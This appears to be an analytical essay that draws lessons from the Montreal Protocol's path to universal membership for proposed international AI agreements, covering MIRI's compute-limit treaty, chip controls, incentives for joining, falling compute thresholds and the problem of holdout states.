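The claim that 198 countries signed in 1987 matters most, because it presents the end of a 22-year process as its start. If every country had signed at once, there would have been none left for the trade restrictions and the Multilateral Fund to bring in, and how countries were brought in is the part of the history most useful to anyone designing an AI treaty. The mistake also hides how long universal membership took, which is a serious omission for people who expect dangerous AI within years. And it works against the hosts' own purpose. One of them imagined how hopeless a lone scientist would feel thinking that "hundreds of countries would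 need to sign on", but the Protocol needed only eleven, with enough big users among them, to take effect. Solomon told the hosts that "some 25 countries" came on board at first, but the page still gives the number as 198.

She herself errs in the other direction by describing the 1987 text as a freeze with a hope of later cuts, which makes the Protocol look like better support for starting with a weak agreement than it is. The text was weak compared with the later phase-outs, but it included a binding promise to halve consumption, which is much more than an agreement to keep talking.

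*Young People's Burden* (2016) reports that uncontrolled growth in HFCs could have added as much as 0.2 watts per square metre of warming effect, nearly cancelling the 0.23 that the phase-out of the older gases should save this century. This is relevant to the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues for an institution that would look for safer designs to replace today's AI systems. They warn that techniques for getting more capability out of small, constrained systems could, if leaked, make the largest existing systems far more powerful. The full history of HFCs would have illustrated that warning well, because HFCs were a substitute that solved one problem and created another.

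### What one case can prove

The ozone treaties show that all the world's governments can accept limits on a profitable technology, however many other treaties fail. Sceptics about AI treaties can still make a narrower claim, that the United States and China will not both hold back a technology that may decide which of them is stronger. The ozone treaties do not refute this claim, because CFCs never offered any country that kind of advantage.

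One success does not show how likely another is, because that also depends on how many comparable attempts failed. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n attempts. If ozone is the only attempt counted, the chance is 2/3. Finke's survey covers five sets of agreements for which worldwide membership was a plausible aim: the ozone treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (190 states), the Biological Weapons Convention (189), the Paris Agreement (194) and the treaty banning nuclear weapons (95). Only the ozone treaties have universal membership, and one success in five gives 2/7, or 29 per cent. One in fifty would give about 4 per cent. These figures are not estimates for AI, because the rule treats every attempt as equally hard, but the result depends heavily on the number of failures, which people who cite only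 ozone leave out.

Lists of the conditions for success have a similar weakness. The three that Grey and Segerie name (consensus, alternatives and payments) were all present in the ozone case, but other factors might have mattered as much, such as the small number of manufacturers (Solomon puts it at perhaps a dozen companies worldwide) and a public that had already begun to give up the product. Climate policy, a rough comparison, also has a scientific consensus, increasingly cheap alternatives and some money for poorer countries. Yet only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted their latest climate plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline, according to Finke. This suggests that the three conditions are probably not enough by themselves.

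## Could the same means bring every state into an AI agreement?

MIRI has proposed the fullest AI counterpart to the ozone treaties' trade restrictions and payments. Incentives like these could probably bring in most countries, which have little prospect of building frontier AI anyway. They would have much less effect on the United States and China, whose consent matters most.

### MIRI's carrots and sticks

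*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train an AI system. Only members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The coalition would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol stopped exporting CFCs to non-parties.

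In a post about countries that stay out of an agreement, MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services developed there, much as the Protocol banned imports of refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs. A ban would be hard to apply to products that those countries only design with AI, such as drugs. A customs officer could not tell that a drug had been designed with AI, just as one could not tell that a circuit board had been cleaned with a CFC solvent.

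MIRI's proposed agreement is stricter than the Montreal Protocol in one respect. The Protocol let a non-party keep its trade if it met the ozone limits and supplied the data to prove it, but a country that followed MIRI's rules without joining would still lose its access to chips. It could rent computing power in member states, where inspectors would monitor it, though MIRI says that members could stop this too.

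MIRI proposes giving countries that join access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, along with technical help and cost-sharing by richer members. The United States and China, initially the only members of the Executive Council, would set and fund the coalition's regular budget, and each could veto any decision. Developing countries would have much less say than they had in the Multilateral Fund, which gave them half the seats on its committee and the power to block a vote.

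The ozone treaties' third inducement, extra time to comply, has no obvious equivalent for AI. The Protocol was easier for China to accept because it allowed ten more years of CFC use, but letting a state continue frontier AI development for that long would defeat the purpose of a halt.

Unlike the Protocol, MIRI's scheme also includes coercion. The ozone parties mostly respond to breaches by helping members comply, and the harshest penalty is losing rights under the treaty, according to *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023). MIRI's scheme would start with sanctions against any country moving towards superintelligence, member or not. The *Summary* of MIRI's draft allows targeted cyber and military operations as a last resort.

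Some governments might join mainly to avoid such an attack, and the ozone treaties provide no evidence of how well that would work. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to treat holdouts, but the North Korean example is not encouraging, because the country built nuclear weapons anyway.

### What governments are offering now

Governments have so far offered much milder commitments. On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories include France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Sierra Leone, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the United States or China. The signatories promise common evaluation methods, incident reporting and clearer accountability, and the developers among them also promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training. None of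 them accepted a limit on computing or offered to pay others to join.

In a video message to a UN summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to get access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). An American company might then sign to keep its customers abroad even if its government stayed out. But signing requires little of a developer at present, so its signature would not show whether the threat of losing market access could enforce a real limit.

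A proposal at the Bridgetown summit came closer to the Multilateral Fund. Participants suggested giving every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks. He has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building.

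Unlike the Multilateral Fund, which paid countries to give up CFCs, these proposals would help countries get more AI, and neither Guterres nor the participants appear to have made that help conditional on accepting a limit. A country that will get the computing power anyway has no extra reason to join a treaty. If governments reserved the regional pools for treaty members and let inspectors in, the pools would closely resemble MIRI's shared clusters.

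Many governments are at least interested. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Most of them lead countries that buy AI from abroad. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the Bridgetown summit that governments like hers should buy a model only if they can cut it off in an emergency.

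### Was ozone just an easy case?

In September 2024 Tom Dlal marked the Protocol's anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum by calling it one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. One reply said the problem was exceptionally easy to solve, because a few plants made the chemicals and substitutes were easy to find. A further reply said that frontier AI is also concentrated, in a handful of companies in one country, so pausing it for a while "wouldn't actually be that hard".

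The second reply is right about concentration, since about a dozen companies made CFCs. But Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, by the estimate Finke uses, so an American pause would soon give China the lead. The first reply exaggerates how easy it was to replace CFCs, but people who gave them up did end up with working refrigerators. A country that gives up frontier AI has only older models, which MIRI would let it keep using.

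The number of producers affects how many governments have to agree, but each government will also consider how much it would give up. In the earlier illustration, complying cost a state 10 and brought it a benefit of 1, and an outsider lost 0.2 in trade for each member, so 45 members were enough to make joining worthwhile. Suppose giving up frontier AI costs a state 100 instead. Even if 194 other states have joined, staying out costs it only 38.8, while joining has a net cost of 99, so it would need a payment of at least 60.2 to join.

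Under the Multilateral Fund, rich countries paid poor ones. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would need the largest payments, but MIRI expects those same two countries to fund the agreement. Other countries probably could not afford to pay them.

A cost of 100 makes sense only for a state that could build frontier AI. Most states couldn't, and would give up little by promising not to build it, so access to chips and shared computing might well be enough to get them to join. Bringing in all but a few states could therefore take fairly small incentives.

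Control of chips would change the numbers for countries in between, which have the money and skills to build frontier AI but import their hardware. If members cut off the supply, such a country could build only much weaker systems outside the agreement, so it might give up 20 by joining rather than 100. The threat would also depend on a few key members rather than on how many countries had joined. According to MIRI's draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

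That is a stronger position than the Montreal Protocol's parties had, because China and India could make their own CFCs. But China is now building its own chip industry, and if it stayed outside the coalition, it could eventually supply other holdouts. DeSombre thought China and India could have formed a separate trading bloc of this kind over CFCs. If China joined the coalition, outsiders would have almost nowhere to buy advanced chips.

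The numbers would change even more if governments all believed that AI could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a government thinks that racing to build superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, which it values as a loss of 2,000. If its rivals have stopped, stopping too removes the whole risk and is worth 200 to it, twice the 100 it gives up. But if they carry on, stopping might only cut the risk to 9 per cent, which is worth 20.

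| State | Cost of joining | Benefit from own restraint | Members needed at 0.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small importer of CFCs | 10 | 1 | 45 |
| Could build frontier AI | 100 | 1 | 495, so it never joins |
| Could build it only with imported chips, which members withhold | 20 | 1 | 95 |
| Fears catastrophe, but rivals carry on | 100 | 20 | 400, so it never joins |
| Fears catastrophe, and rivals stop | 100 | 200 | None |

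These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why a government that believes in the danger still needs an agreement. It wants to know that its main rivals will stop too. MIRI's drafters wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

Members could also put more trade at stake for countries that stay out. Lundberg and colleagues found that countries ratified the Protocol's later amendments faster when they had signed regional trade agreements, especially ones with clauses on ozone-depleting substances. A government that delayed ratification risked losing the gains from the whole trade deal, which could be worth far more than its trade in CFCs. This is some of the better evidence that trade pressure works, but it concerns amendments to a treaty that most of the countries had already joined. I would not expect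 an ordinary trade deal to outweigh the value of frontier AI to the United States or China.

### Can a limit on computing hold?

A tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage whoever releases it, so by limiting tonnes the parties limited the harm. A limit on computing is different because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. MIRI cites an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fit under MIRI's limit of 10^24 in a little over four years.

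Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people often overestimate how much computing its models take to train. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power, because unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than expected.

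It is a bigger problem for proposals with higher limits. An agreement that allowed training runs of up to 10^26 operations would have let Anthropic build most of this year's models. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower. A low limit may also hold better than the average trend suggests. Many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, according to Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, so developers below the limit would miss part of the gain.

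MIRI's coalition could also keep lowering the limit. Its director-general could lower it immediately, but the change would need the Executive Council's approval to last beyond 30 days. This resembles the Protocol's adjustments, which bind every party without a new ratification. But with each cut, smaller clusters could exceed the limit. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips unmonitored, since they would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. After four years of threefold annual improvements in training efficiency, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable system in about nine days.

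The drafters therefore also want to restrict research on better algorithms, which would make the agreement's limit easier to get around. The ozone treaties had no such restriction. Governments wanted chemists to keep working, because every new substitute made CFCs easier to give up. MIRI thinks this restriction is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

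Others would change what the limit measures. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests restricting all the computing that companies use to make AI more capable, including experiments, rather than the size of one training run. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Pretraining loss reflects ability more closely than a count of operations does. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

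### Does the last state matter?

Universal membership did not stop CFC production in China. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions of CFC-11, used mainly in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, which emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. By 2019 the region's emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

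The ozone layer could withstand several years of cheating, and Timor-Leste not joining until 2009, because each tonne adds only a little to the damage. The chemical also drifted over other countries, where scientists could measure it, but a secret training run leaves no such trace in the air. MIRI's drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 advanced chips from their size and power use, but might find it quite difficult to detect clusters of fewer than 100.

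MIRI therefore worries much more about states outside the agreement than the ozone parties had to. It warns in its post that a single reckless project in one of those states could cancel out every member's caution. It estimates that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. Yet MIRI also says that partial membership "is not a deal-breaker", as long as the members control advanced chips and the factories that make them.

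These positions are compatible if the requirement is that every country lack the means to build superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. A holdout that could not replace its chips would fall further behind as they wore out and became obsolete. The case then depends entirely on how well the coalition controls chips and research. Another hundred signatories would add little unless they had chips, researchers or somewhere to hide a data centre.

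Finke similarly assumes that the NATO states and China sign while some countries with less but still significant ability stay out. Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The notice period gives members time to leave before an outsider overtakes them, but it also means one capable holdout could end the agreement.

A country's reason for staying out of a treaty matters more than how long it stays out. The last 22 members of the Montreal Protocol had no large CFC industry to protect. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has almost as many members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to. An AI agreement without Nauru would be in much the same position as the ozone treaties in 2000, which Nauru had not yet joined. But if a country stayed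 out because it wanted to build superintelligence, the agreement would have failed at its main task, even if every other state had joined.

At the start, then, the United States, China and the countries that control the chip supply matter far more to an AI agreement than the last countries to join. That could change, because better algorithms would let more and more countries build dangerous AI with the chips they already have. Latecomers to the ozone treaties, by contrast, mattered less every year as substitutes got cheaper. If an AI agreement took 22 years to reach its last member, as the Protocol did, that country might by then be able to build the kind of dangerous AI that only the United States and China could build when the agreement began.
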